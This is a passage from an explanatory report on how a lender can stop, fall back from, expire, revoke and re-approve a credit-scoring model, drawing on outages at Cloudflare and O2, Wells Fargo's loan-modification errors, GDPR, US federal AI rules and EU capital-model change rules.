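The earlier version may also share the fault. Versions 2.9 and 3.2 both use the bureau's repayment history, so neither is safe if the bureau sends the wrong dates. A lender that bought Equifax's faulty features in 2022 could not have corrected its scores by reinstalling an earlier model. At Knight Capital, removing the new code made the losses worse because the old faulty code was still on the servers.

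The fallback should therefore depend on where the fault seems to be. Version 2.9 is suitable if the fault is in version 3.2's own weights or feature code, and the simple scorecard is suitable if the bureau data is bad. If nobody knows the cause, the scorecard with human review is safer than version 2.9 because it shares less with the model that failed.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. It uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model depends on a file that lists its features. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every few minutes and send it to every machine in the network.

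*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how this file brought down much of the network. At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the 200-feature limit of the software that read it. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

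Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its routing software, and the old version failed differently from the new one. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A credit model that loses its inputs could fail in the same way, giving every applicant the same score without showing an error.

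Staff took a long time to find the cause. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. At 13:05, the team moved two internal services to an earlier version of the routing software, which reduced the harm even though that version had the same problem. The main outage ended after Cloudflare sent an earlier feature file to the whole network at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. At the example lender, 1,500 people would have applied in that time.

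As service recovered, so many customers tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel that they overwhelmed it until about 15:30.

Prince's list of remedies included more kill switches that work across the whole network. Seventeen days later, on 5 December, Cloudflare caused another outage by using a kill switch it already had. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, but an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody needed the tool that day and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off.

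The kill switch skipped the test rules, as it should, but a later line of code looked for their results, found none and failed. For about 25 minutes, websites that carried roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The bug had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes the irony that a system for improving reliability had caused the failure.

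Both accounts of the causes come from Cloudflare, and in December the switch turned off firewall tests, not a model. But a lender's software could easily contain the same kind of bug. For example, the stop flag could make the system skip version 3.2, and the pricing model or the letter-writing program would then try to read a score that doesn't exist.

### Rehearsing the fallback

The December outage shows that a switch can work several times and still fail on a target nobody has tried. If the stop authority can halt one product, one country or everything, the lender has to rehearse each kind of stop. Each rehearsal should continue until an applicant has a decision and a letter, since the error may come well after the software skips the model.

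Version 2.9 needs to be tested more often. The lender can run it in *shadow mode*, where it scores every application but its scores don't affect decisions. When the web team removes the employment question, version 2.9's scores will diverge from version 3.2's that day, and staff can repair version 2.9 before anyone needs it. Shadow mode costs little for a simple formula. It won't expose a fault in data that both versions share or show whether the underwriters can cope, so they need drills as well. In a two-hour daytime drill, they could time themselves on the cases that triage would send them to see whether 25 a day is realistic.

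Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) also reports that the company's security systems kept employees from tools they needed during both incidents, and that some internal systems were down because they depended on the failed network. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. It says its changes would have prevented both outages, but only another failure of the same kind could test that claim.

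One of those changes is to release most settings gradually and reverse them automatically if errors rise. Using a gradual release for a kill switch would slow the stop, but the example lender can tolerate a short delay. If it stops the model on one of its four servers and monitors errors for two minutes before stopping the rest, the other three make about a dozen more decisions.

In another change, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good file when it can't read a new one. If there is no good file, it lets traffic through without a bot score. A lender can also keep using its last good file, provided that file still suits the current data, but it can't let applications through without a score. That would mean lending to everyone, which at an average of 5,000 euros a loan would come to 2.5 million euros an hour.

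### What the lender owes people who are waiting

Regulation B, which implements the American law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action*. The lender can approve or refuse the application, ask for missing information or make a counteroffer, which is an offer on different terms. A lender should assume that the deadline still applies if it stops its model. On the figures above, an American lender that relied on 40 underwriters alone would be on course to miss the deadline for people who applied on the third day.

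If a lender lowers its maximum loan, someone who asks for 8,000 dollars and is offered 3,000 has legally received a counteroffer. If they don't accept it, the lender must send them a notice of refusal within 90 days of making the offer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025). The lender doesn't have to keep the offer open for the full 90 days. The CFPB says a lender can combine the counteroffer and the notice in one letter, which avoids sending thousands of second letters after a stop.

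The rules limit when a lender with a long queue can label difficult applications "incomplete". If an application lacks some information but contains enough for a decision, the lender may decide it, but can't give incompleteness as the reason for a refusal. The lender can instead send a notice asking for what is missing, the CFPB explains. This is useful if the fallback needs something that version 3.2 didn't, such as a payslip. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has met its duty to notify them but must still keep the records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

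The reasons in a refusal letter must also come from whatever made the decision. If an underwriter refuses someone because their income doesn't match their bank statements, the letter has to give that reason. A letter program that still uses version 3.2's list of reasons might list a missed payment that the underwriter never considered.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

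The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of this article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. So a lender can't avoid Article 22 by replacing version 3.2 with a bureau's score and having an employee confirm the result. The simple scorecard and version 2.9 are automated too, so applicants rejected using either one have the same rights as before.

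These rights take up staff time when the lender has the least to spare. If 3,600 people a day receive an automated refusal and one in twenty asks for human review, the underwriters have 180 extra cases a day. The fallback plan has to reserve 18% of their daily capacity for these reviews.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender therefore has more freedom to choose an automated fallback, but still needs people to handle challenges.

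### Finding and repairing past decisions

A fallback protects only the people who apply after the stop. In the earlier example, version 3.2 made 3,800 decisions between the start of the fault and the stop. If refusals had doubled from 30% to 60%, about 1,140 of those people would have been wrongly refused a loan.

The refusal rate can show how many people a fault affected but not who they were, and it doesn't change if the fault wrongly refuses 200 people and wrongly approves 200 others. To find the people affected, the lender has to take every application from the affected period, correct the faulty input, run the approved version again and compare the new result with the old one. This works only if the lender has stored the inputs and recorded which version it used for each decision. The corrected inputs must describe the applicant as they were on the day of the original decision, because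 a debt taken on later doesn't affect whether the refusal was right.

The lender then has to reach people who may have given up or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It can offer them the loan on the original terms and consider paying the difference if they took a more expensive one. Reviewing 1,140 files by hand takes the 40 underwriters just over a day, and they clear nothing from the queue during that time.

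Wells Fargo's treatment of struggling homeowners shows how badly a repair can go. The bank used formulas to decide whether borrowers who had fallen behind qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that lets them keep their home. From at least 2011 until April 2018, errors in those formulas overstated lawyers' fees, and some borrowers who qualified got no offer.

According to the CFPB order, the bank learned of the problem in late 2013. After a review, it concluded that borrowers' chances of a modification had not suffered, and it tried to correct the fee calculation. In March 2018, it discovered that the correction hadn't worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. The bank had kept using the tool for more than four years after learning of an error in it. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

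Estimates of the harm kept rising. Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) reported that in August 2018 Wells Fargo said it had failed to grant loan modifications to about 625 customers and had foreclosed on 400 of them. American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes* reported that the error ran from April 2010 to October 2015. Three months later, the bank extended the period to April 2018 and raised the figures to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures, according to Fortune (2018). By December 2022, the CFPB put the number of mortgage accounts at about 3,200 and the payments at about $77.2 million, roughly $24,000 per account.

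These counts don't measure quite the same thing. The last one covers every account with an incorrect outcome from the bank's efforts to help borrowers avoid foreclosure, which may be a wider group. Even so, the final bill was almost ten times the first reserve, so a lender should treat its own first count as a minimum.

A fallback alone wouldn't have solved this, because the bank had persuaded itself that the error was harmless. Two simpler steps might have. The bank could have rerun old cases after the 2013 correction, which would probably have shown that the fees were still wrong. It could also have delayed foreclosures on borrowers the error might have affected, since a delay is far easier to reverse than a completed foreclosure, and kept using the tool for everyone else.

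OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) later imposed versions of both. It required Wells Fargo to test its tools after each change and, when it found errors, to decide whether to halt foreclosures on the affected borrowers until it had compensated them. The bank also had to keep those borrowers' loans until then, unless an investor had a contractual right to move them. It had to write emergency plans that set out who could make which decisions and provided enough trained staff. The OCC ended the order in March 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

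## Should an approval end by itself?

The lender's approval of version 3.2 runs out on 30 June 2027. The lender can set its servers to keep using the model, limit what it decides, or stop using it at midnight if the committee forgets to renew the approval. The lender has to choose in advance, because people who have forgotten the date won't be there to choose.

People who favour automatic expiry argue that staff easily put off a review while a model seems to work. Wells Fargo used its loan modification tool for more than four years after learning of an error in it. A yearly approval would have required somebody to sign for the tool again several times, although a careless reviewer might have signed each time. Expiry also ends approvals for forgotten models, which may have nobody left to revoke them after the owner leaves and the team breaks up.

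Their opponents reply that a missed renewal has almost nothing to do with how well the model works. Version 3.2 works as well on 1 July as it did on 30 June. If the renewal was missed because the committee's secretary was on holiday, halting the model would disrupt 12,000 applications a day for no benefit.

A missed renewal is weak evidence of trouble, since an owner who ignores several reminders is probably not checking the model either. Whether that is enough reason to stop the model depends on the fallback. With the invented costs used earlier, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 15 if version 2.9 can take over, but only when it is above 1 in 6 if applications have to wait in a queue.

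### A reminder, a narrower scope or a full stop

Suppose the committee renews version 3.2 a month late. The lender receives 360,000 applications that month, and 40% of applicants ask for 3,000 euros or less.

| What happens on the date | Decided by version 3.2 | Sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get a reminder | 360,000 | None |
| The scope shrinks to loans of up to 3,000 euros | 144,000 | 216,000 |
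| The servers stop using the model | None | 360,000 |

A reminder is enough for a minor forecasting tool. For a high-tier model, the lender could combine all three by sending reminders 90, 30 and 7 days ahead, cutting the maximum loan on 30 June, and blocking the model on 31 July. The signed approval would contain both dates and both limits, so the software could apply them without a further decision. An owner who missed the reminders would notice the queue of larger loans and still have a month to get the model reviewed.

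If the approval ends at midnight on 30 June 2027, it will run out when few people are at work. That day is a Wednesday, so ten in the morning would be safer. Version 2.9's approval for use in reserve should end on another day, or the lender could lose its model and its main fallback together. The lender also needs a rule for extensions. If one manager can grant 14 more days as often as they like, the model can run for years without a review.

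### An expiry date inside a supplier's software

An expiry that nobody knows about does only harm. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services because a security certificate had expired in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson. A certificate is a signed statement, with an end date, that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular owner. Ericsson had written this one into the program. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers.

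O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes but took around 12 hours to find a working fix. It then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. The same fault hit SoftBank in Japan, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the fault to two software versions used in several countries. Every network with an affected version faced the same expiry date, so trying the software on one network first would not have helped.

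Ofcom found that O2 had not broken any rules. Nobody had told O2 about the built-in certificate, and although Ofcom considered O2's acceptance tests robust, they were not designed to find such an error. Ofcom now expects operators to get specific assurances from suppliers about how those suppliers manage certificates.

A lender that rents a fraud score or buys scoring software should ask its suppliers the same question, and add certificates and software licences to its list of dates. It can also run a copy of the whole system with the clock set forward by a month, then by a year. This could reveal a forgotten date in software on the lender's own machines, but not one on a supplier's servers. The example lender would receive 11,500 applications in 23 hours.

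Nobody chose the certificate's end date because they thought Ericsson's software would be unsafe after 6 December. The case is therefore a stronger argument against hidden dates and missing fallbacks than against making a committee renew its approval.

### Permission to operate in the US government

American federal agencies have long used approvals with end dates. Before an agency puts an information system into use, a senior official must accept its security risks and sign an *authorisation to operate*. The process follows NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

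Agencies once had to repeat the authorisation every three years. In 2014, NIST published a guide to replacing that rule with continuous assessment, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* explains that under the newer approach, the official can set a review schedule instead of an end date. An event can also trigger a review. This suits systems that change every week, because a three-year-old assessment may describe software that no longer exists. But without an end date, the permission won't lapse by itself if the reviews stop.

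Reviews faltered at the CFPB, the regulator that found the fault at Equifax. The Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program* (2025) found that the agency was not maintaining its authorisations for many systems and was accepting risks by memorandum, without a documented analysis. Briefly's *US CFPB's infosec posture crumbles amid staff exodus*, an aggregator's summary, reports that 35 systems had authorisations that had expired or never existed.

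The agency had lost many of the people who did this work. Contractors made up about 65% of those supporting its security programme at the start of 2025 and 25% by the end of February, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB inspector general says bureau's information security program is ineffective* (2025). The chief risk officer left in March, and the agency did not fill the post. Yet the systems kept running, so expiry dates that existed only on paper failed when they should have been most useful, after the reviewers had left. Automatic blocking would have enforced the dates, but it would also have shut down systems at an agency with few people left to renew their approvals.

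#### The April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21, later gave US agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. After that, an agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacks them. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things such as credit. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a route of appeal. The memorandum binds federal agencies, not private lenders, and the agencies' AI systems still need an authorisation to operate.

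The deadline has lawful exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. That officer can also waive a safeguard if the safeguard would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, may revoke it at any time, and must report a grant or revocation to the White House budget office within 30 days.

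The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. Journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Hardly any agency used a waiver.

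Some of the relabelling may have been right. Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot office assistants, which may not decide anything about anyone's rights. Still, a deadline that applies only to high-impact uses gives agencies a reason to argue that a use isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, for example, describes a dispute at the Small Business Administration over a pilot model that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent. The inspector general thought the model was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed.

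The IRS missed the deadline but kept using its models. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that an inspector general examined five high-impact models that help select work for IRS staff and found no documented impact assessment for two of them. The other three had been assessed under older guidance. The IRS promised to complete assessments for its deployed models by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

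M-25-21 was still in use in autumn 2026. In August, the government's personnel office applied it to hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the office does not generally consider an AI summary of a candidate high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record, but it does if the official merely accepts the output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security cites the memorandum in a revised policy, which lets its chief AI officer waive the department's own rules but not government-wide ones.

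The deadline led some agencies to withdraw models. But the agency that wanted to keep a model also decided whether the deadline applied to it, and the software did not shut off models that missed the deadline. A lender that wants its end dates enforced should have someone outside the lending department approve any change of risk tier in the months before an approval expires.

### How a revocation reaches every server

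Each server can detect that an approval has expired by comparing the end date with its own clock, but revocation requires a message. Websites have had this problem with revocation for decades, since a browser that holds a valid-looking certificate has to find out whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

Issuers first published *revocation lists*, signed lists of the certificates they had withdrawn. The lists grew long, and a browser using yesterday's list would miss today's revocations. *Online status checks* let the browser check one certificate at a time with the issuer. These checks slowed page loading and revealed to the issuer which sites people visited. Most browsers also accepted the certificate if they got no response, so an attacker who could intercept a connection could defeat the check by blocking it.

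The industry has therefore moved towards certificates that expire quickly. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its online status service in August 2025. Under the 47-day limit, an organisation with 1,000 certificates will have to renew each one about eight times a year instead of once, which is practical only if the renewals are automated.

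Software can renew a web certificate because the issuer mostly has to confirm who controls the domain. Renewing the approval of a credit model should involve a fresh judgement, and a program that renewed it every 47 days would remove the reason for having an end date. The lender can use two periods instead. The committee's approval might last a year, while a separate signed statement that the approval is still in force lasts only minutes. Software can renew the statement until someone revokes the approval.

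#### Old files with genuine signatures

A short-lived statement also protects against an attacker who controls the storage. Servers that check each version against the list of current approvals won't run the withdrawn version 2.7, but the attacker could replace the list with a validly signed copy from when 2.7 was still approved.

The Update Framework, a published design for distributing software updates, covers several attacks that use outdated files. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker passes off an older file as current. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps supplying the same outdated file so that the user never learns of a newer one.

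The framework gives its signed files version numbers and expiry dates. A client (the program that fetches updates) remembers the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower, which stops a rollback. The operator must re-sign a small file called the timestamp at short intervals, and this file names the latest version of the others. The timestamp in a VMware test example has version number 2 and an expiry date of 13 April 2022. If the attacker withholds new files, the old timestamp soon expires. Under an early specification in Nmap's archive, the update should then end with an error.

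An attacker who can intercept the connection can always block updates, but the specification is meant to keep a client's failure to update from going unnoticed. An error stops the update but leaves the installed program running, so a lender that wants the model itself to stop has to add that rule to the check before each decision.

The example lender could number its list of approvals in the same way. List 41 might name version 3.2 for live use. To return to version 2.9, the lender would publish list 42, so the list number rises even though the model version falls. Servers should keep an expired list so that they still have its number. In a *fast-forward attack*, someone who briefly obtains the signing key issues list 999,999,999. Every genuine list would then look out of date until the lender replaced the key and reset the list number stored on the servers.

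Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat they address as "pretty narrow". For a lender, an attack may be less likely than an accidental loss of connection, but either can leave a server with a stale list, and the expiry date protects against both.

### How long a server can rely on its last answer

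Suppose each server fetches a new signed statement every *R* minutes, and each statement is valid for *L* minutes from the moment of signing. Three results follow if *L* is longer than *R*:

- A connected server learns of a revocation at its next fetch, so within *R* minutes.
- A cut-off server may have received its last statement just before the revocation. It stops when that statement expires, so within *L* minutes.
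- When the approval service fails, each server's statement is at most *R* minutes old. The servers can therefore continue for at least *L* − *R* minutes.

With *R* = 2 and *L* = 10, a cut-off server at the example lender could decide at most 83 more cases after a revocation (500 × 10/60), even if it handled every application. With its usual quarter of the traffic, it would decide about 21.

| *R* | *L* | Cases after a revocation, connected | Cases after a revocation, cut off | Outage tolerated for at least |
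|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 | 83 | 8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 4 hours | 17 | 2,000 | 3 hours 58 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 4 hours | 250 | 2,000 | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Shortening *R* improves both the response to revocation and the tolerance of outages, with little downside beyond some extra network traffic. Each minute added to *L* extends protection against outages but also gives a cut-off server another minute to use a revoked model.

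The calculation relies on accurate clocks. A server whose clock is five minutes slow would accept a ten-minute statement for 15 minutes, and one whose clock is more than ten minutes fast would reject every statement it received. The lender should monitor the clocks and raise an alarm if they differ by a few seconds.

The stop flag described earlier follows the same rule, with a fetch every 10 seconds and a limit of 60 seconds. A server that loses its connection entirely would therefore stop within a minute, regardless of *L*. The longer limit, *L*, matters when a server can still read the flag but can't reach the approval service.

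### When to refuse and when to carry on

If a check shows that an approval is missing, revoked or past its end date, the server should refuse to use the model. The choice between failing closed and failing open arises only when the server can't complete the check.

At the invented costs, failing open (carrying on) through a short, accidental outage is cheaper than failing closed. At the 99.9% reliability assumed earlier, the approval service is down for 8.8 hours a year. Version 2.9, the best fallback, needs a statement from the same service, so failing closed could stop it too and leave applications in a queue. That would cost 2,500 euros an hour, or about 22,000 euros a year. Suppose the lender also revokes one approval a year, at a random moment, because the model is faulty. There is a one in a thousand chance that this happens during an outage. If the whole 8.8 hours came as one outage,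 the faulty model would then run for another 4.4 hours on average, at 15,000 euros an hour. The expected cost of failing open is therefore 0.001 × 4.4 × 15,000, or 66 euros a year.

This comparison doesn't hold when the outage and the revocation have a common cause. An attacker who has installed an old version has a strong reason to block the approval service, and a bad release can damage both the model and the connection. Failing open without a limit also lets a server that never reconnects use a revoked model for months. So the lender should keep using the model for a fixed time and then stop, which is what *L* does.

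On these figures, accidents alone don't justify a limit as strict as ten minutes. If the outages last five minutes each, *L* = 10 covers all of them. If there are two outages of more than four hours each, it saves at least 16 minutes out of 8.8 hours. A limit of a few hours is reasonable for version 3.2, as long as the stop flag works independently and can halt a dangerous model in seconds. The lender could shorten the limit during a suspected attack, when a server is much more likely to be missing a revocation.

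Some systems may need the opposite rule. In his memorandum, Vought asks agencies to build in a fail-safe where practicable, but he gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for a person's consent if it is to prevent harm. For such a mechanism, not acting could be the more dangerous failure. O2's customers would probably also have been better off if the software had raised an alarm about the certificate and kept the network running.

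### Choosing the period

The length of the approval itself is a separate question from *L*. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let *T* be the number of years between reviews, *k* the cost of one review, *f* the number of serious faults a year that only a review would find, and *c* the yearly cost of leaving such a fault in place. Faults that arise at random wait *T*/2 years on average, so:

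yearly cost = *k*/*T* + *f* × *c* × *T*/2

The cost is lowest when the period between reviews is *T* = √(2*k* / (*f* × *c*)). If a review costs 20,000 euros (*k*), a fault arises every five years (*f* = 0.2 a year), and leaving one in place costs 400,000 euros a year (*c*), the best period is about eight and a half months. A full year costs only 6% more, so the lender can choose a convenient date at little extra cost. Three years would cost more than twice as much as the best period.

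A blocking expiry adds the risk of a missed renewal. Suppose this happens at one renewal in 50 and the model is off for a 60-hour weekend. If version 2.9 is ready to take over, the outage costs 1,000 euros an hour, which adds an average of 1,200 euros to the cost of each renewal and hardly changes the best period. If the website refuses everyone instead, the outage costs 35,000 euros an hour, which adds an average of 42,000 euros and raises the best period to about 15 months. A lender with a poor fallback therefore has a reason to review its models less often, which is a good argument for fixing the fallback first.

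Lenders could measure most of these quantities, but neither the federal audits nor the bank guidance supplies them. For every renewal, a lender should record the date of the last review, the cost of the new one, whether the new review found a serious fault, and when that fault began. It should also log every missed renewal and how long the model was restricted or off. To help set *L*, it should record how long each outage of the approval service lasted and how long each revocation took to reach the last server.

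A trial would give better evidence. A supervisor could ask several banks to randomly assign similar models to reviews every six or every 18 months, then compare how many decisions each group made with faults that the reviews later uncovered. One bank would probably have too few models to tell a real difference from chance. If one in 20 models has a serious fault, a group of 100 would contain only about five with one.

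## Which changes need a new approval?

Version 3.2 will probably need changing before its approval ends. The lender may want a stricter cut-off, the credit bureau may add a field, or an engineer may find a bug. Any such change produces a new version, and servers that check approvals will not run it until someone signs an approval for it.

Requiring the full committee to approve every edit delays repairs until its next meeting. But if the model's owner decides which edits are minor, a series of small edits can produce a model very different from the one the committee approved. Suppose the owner may approve any change that alters fewer than 2% of decisions. Ten changes that each alter 1.5%, all for different applicants, would each follow the rule but together alter 15% of the approved version's decisions.

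### Comparing files and comparing decisions

A lender can check whether a model has changed by comparing digests, which reveals any change to a file. It can also replay stored applications through the old and new versions and compare the decisions, though the two tests can give different results.

Suppose an engineer adds a comment to the feature code to explain a formula. Comments don't affect how code runs, so every applicant gets the same score as before. But the comment changes the file's digest, so the servers reject the file.

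Suppose the service that checks income starts reporting it after tax instead of before. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month before tax and 2,200 after, and would have monthly repayments of 900. The share of income that goes on debt rises from 30% to 41%, so a policy rule with a 40% limit refuses the loan, even though every digest is still correct.

A replay would miss the new income figures too, because the stored applications contain the old ones. To catch this change, the lender would have to request fresh data on people it had already checked, or have a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes. Replaying a week's 84,000 applications would catch most rare cases, but it could miss a bug that appears only on 29 February.

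The lender can combine the tests by requiring a signature for every new digest and using the effect on decisions to help determine who signs. If a replay shows no differences after the engineer's comment, the committee could let a validator sign within minutes.

The same route works for some urgent repairs. When the bureau changes a code overnight and version 3.2 misreads it, staff can convert a sample of the new records back to the old code and run them through version 3.2. If the corrected version gives the same decisions on the unconverted records, the repair has restored what the committee approved.

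### How European supervisors sort changes

The most developed rules on model changes in credit cover the models that banks use to calculate their required capital, the funds that absorb losses. A loan of 100 euros with a risk weight of 75% counts as 75 euros of *risk-weighted exposure*, and the bank must hold capital of at least 8% of that, or 6 euros. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, a bank in the European Union may, with a supervisor's permission, use its own models to estimate the risk instead of using standard weights.

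The permission covers using the model to calculate capital, not to accept or refuse applicants, although EU law also requires the bank to give the model's ratings an essential role in approving credit. These rules don't bind the example lender, because it uses standard weights, but it can adopt parts of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three classes. A change belongs in a class if it is of a listed kind or if it lowers risk-weighted exposure by enough:

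| Class | What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposure that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Get permission first | 15% for the loans the model covers, or 1.5% for the whole bank |
| Prior notice | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | 5% for the loans the model covers |
| Later notice | Report it afterwards, at least once a year | None; this class takes everything else |

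The thresholds count only decreases in the capital requirement, because a bank gains when its requirement drops. This makes them a poor measure for a lender that cares about its applicants. After a change, the lender could refuse thousands of people who would have repaid, and the thresholds would miss it if the capital requirement rose. The example lender would do better to measure the share of decisions that change and look at who is affected.

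The European Commission also bars banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and tells them to choose the higher class when in doubt. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes technical rules for EU banks, has drafted a revision. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would count changes made at the same time as one change. It would do the same for changes of the same nature, with an exception for those phased in over more than a year.

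Changes of different kinds made at different times still count separately. If four of them each lower the risk-weighted exposure by 4.9%, together they lower it by 18%, although none reaches even the 5% threshold. Many would need notice anyway because of their type, and supervisors can intervene at any time. The example lender can close this gap by comparing each new version with the last one the full committee approved, rather than with the previous version.

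#### Fewer approvals, and later checks

The revision is mainly meant to reduce the number of changes that need permission. Applications had taken up so much of supervisors' time that banks had to wait to repair known weaknesses in their models, according to EBA (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. Banks' requests for first approvals or material changes prompted more than 90% of them, ECB (2026) reports. Approvals took 12 to 18 months or more, according to Thiele's post on a consultancy's blog, *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*.

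Under the revision, a bank would still need permission for fundamental changes, whatever their effect on capital, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network. Adding a risk factor would usually require only prior notice. The EBA considered relying on the capital thresholds alone, which would have cut the number of changes classed as material by about 70%. It rejected this option because a change in how a model ranks borrowers may affect capital only at another stage of the business cycle.

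The EBA accepts that supervisors will have to tolerate more risk if fewer changes need approval. It tested its proposals on investigations from 2022 to 2024, when many banks were still repairing their models under a special programme, so future changes may look different. According to the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions*, the revision was with the Commission in June 2026 and did not yet apply.

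Banks keep some discretion because each one defines for itself when a change in ranking is fundamental. To limit this discretion, someone independent inside the bank must review how it classified the change, and the bank must give notice before it drops or loosens a validation test. The example lender could easily adopt both safeguards.

The ECB also announced that from 1 October 2026, banks could start using most material changes soon after sending a complete application, provided that their internal control staff credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has investigated a change, risk weights must stay at or above 98% of their previous level, so a change that would lower them by 10% lowers them by only 2% at first. If the bank extends a model to new kinds of loans, the minimum is 100%. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait before using the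 change.

The floor protects the bank's solvency, but not an applicant whom a faulty new version refuses. To protect applicants, the example lender could run the old and new versions together for a few weeks and send every case on which they disagree to its underwriters. If the versions disagree on 3% of applications, the underwriters would get 360 cases a day, well within the 1,000 they can handle. At 10%, they would get 1,200, and the lender should not be using the new version yet.

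### Four changes to version 3.2

The example lender could sort its own changes like this:

| Change | What changes in the files | Check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off rises from 620 to 630 | Settings | Replay, with notice to the validator | The owner, within a range the committee has approved |
| Refit on newer loans | Model file | Short validation | The validator and the committee's chair |
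| New feature | Almost everything | Full validation | The committee |
| Extension to small businesses | Nothing | Full validation on small businesses | The committee |

#### A higher cut-off

Suppose the lender's cut-off is 620 points, which corresponds to a 6% chance of default, and safer applicants score higher. If every 40 points doubles the odds of repayment, raising the cut-off to 630 lowers the highest accepted chance of default to about 5.1%. If 4% of applicants score between 620 and 629, the lender will then refuse another 480 people a day.

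Each applicant's score stays the same, so the validator has no new estimates to check. The capital rules would probably not treat this as a change to the rating system. But 480 refusals a day matter to the applicants, and they may fall mostly on one group, such as younger people. A replay can show whether they do before the change takes effect. The committee could approve a range in advance, say 610 to 640, and ask only for notice of moves within it. Moves outside the range would need a new approval.

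#### A refit on newer loans

A refit keeps the features and the formula but recalculates the weights. Under the EBA's revision, a bank can usually report a refit afterwards if it adds only the latest year of data. A refit that changes more than this needs prior notice, and one that fundamentally changes the ranking of borrowers needs permission.

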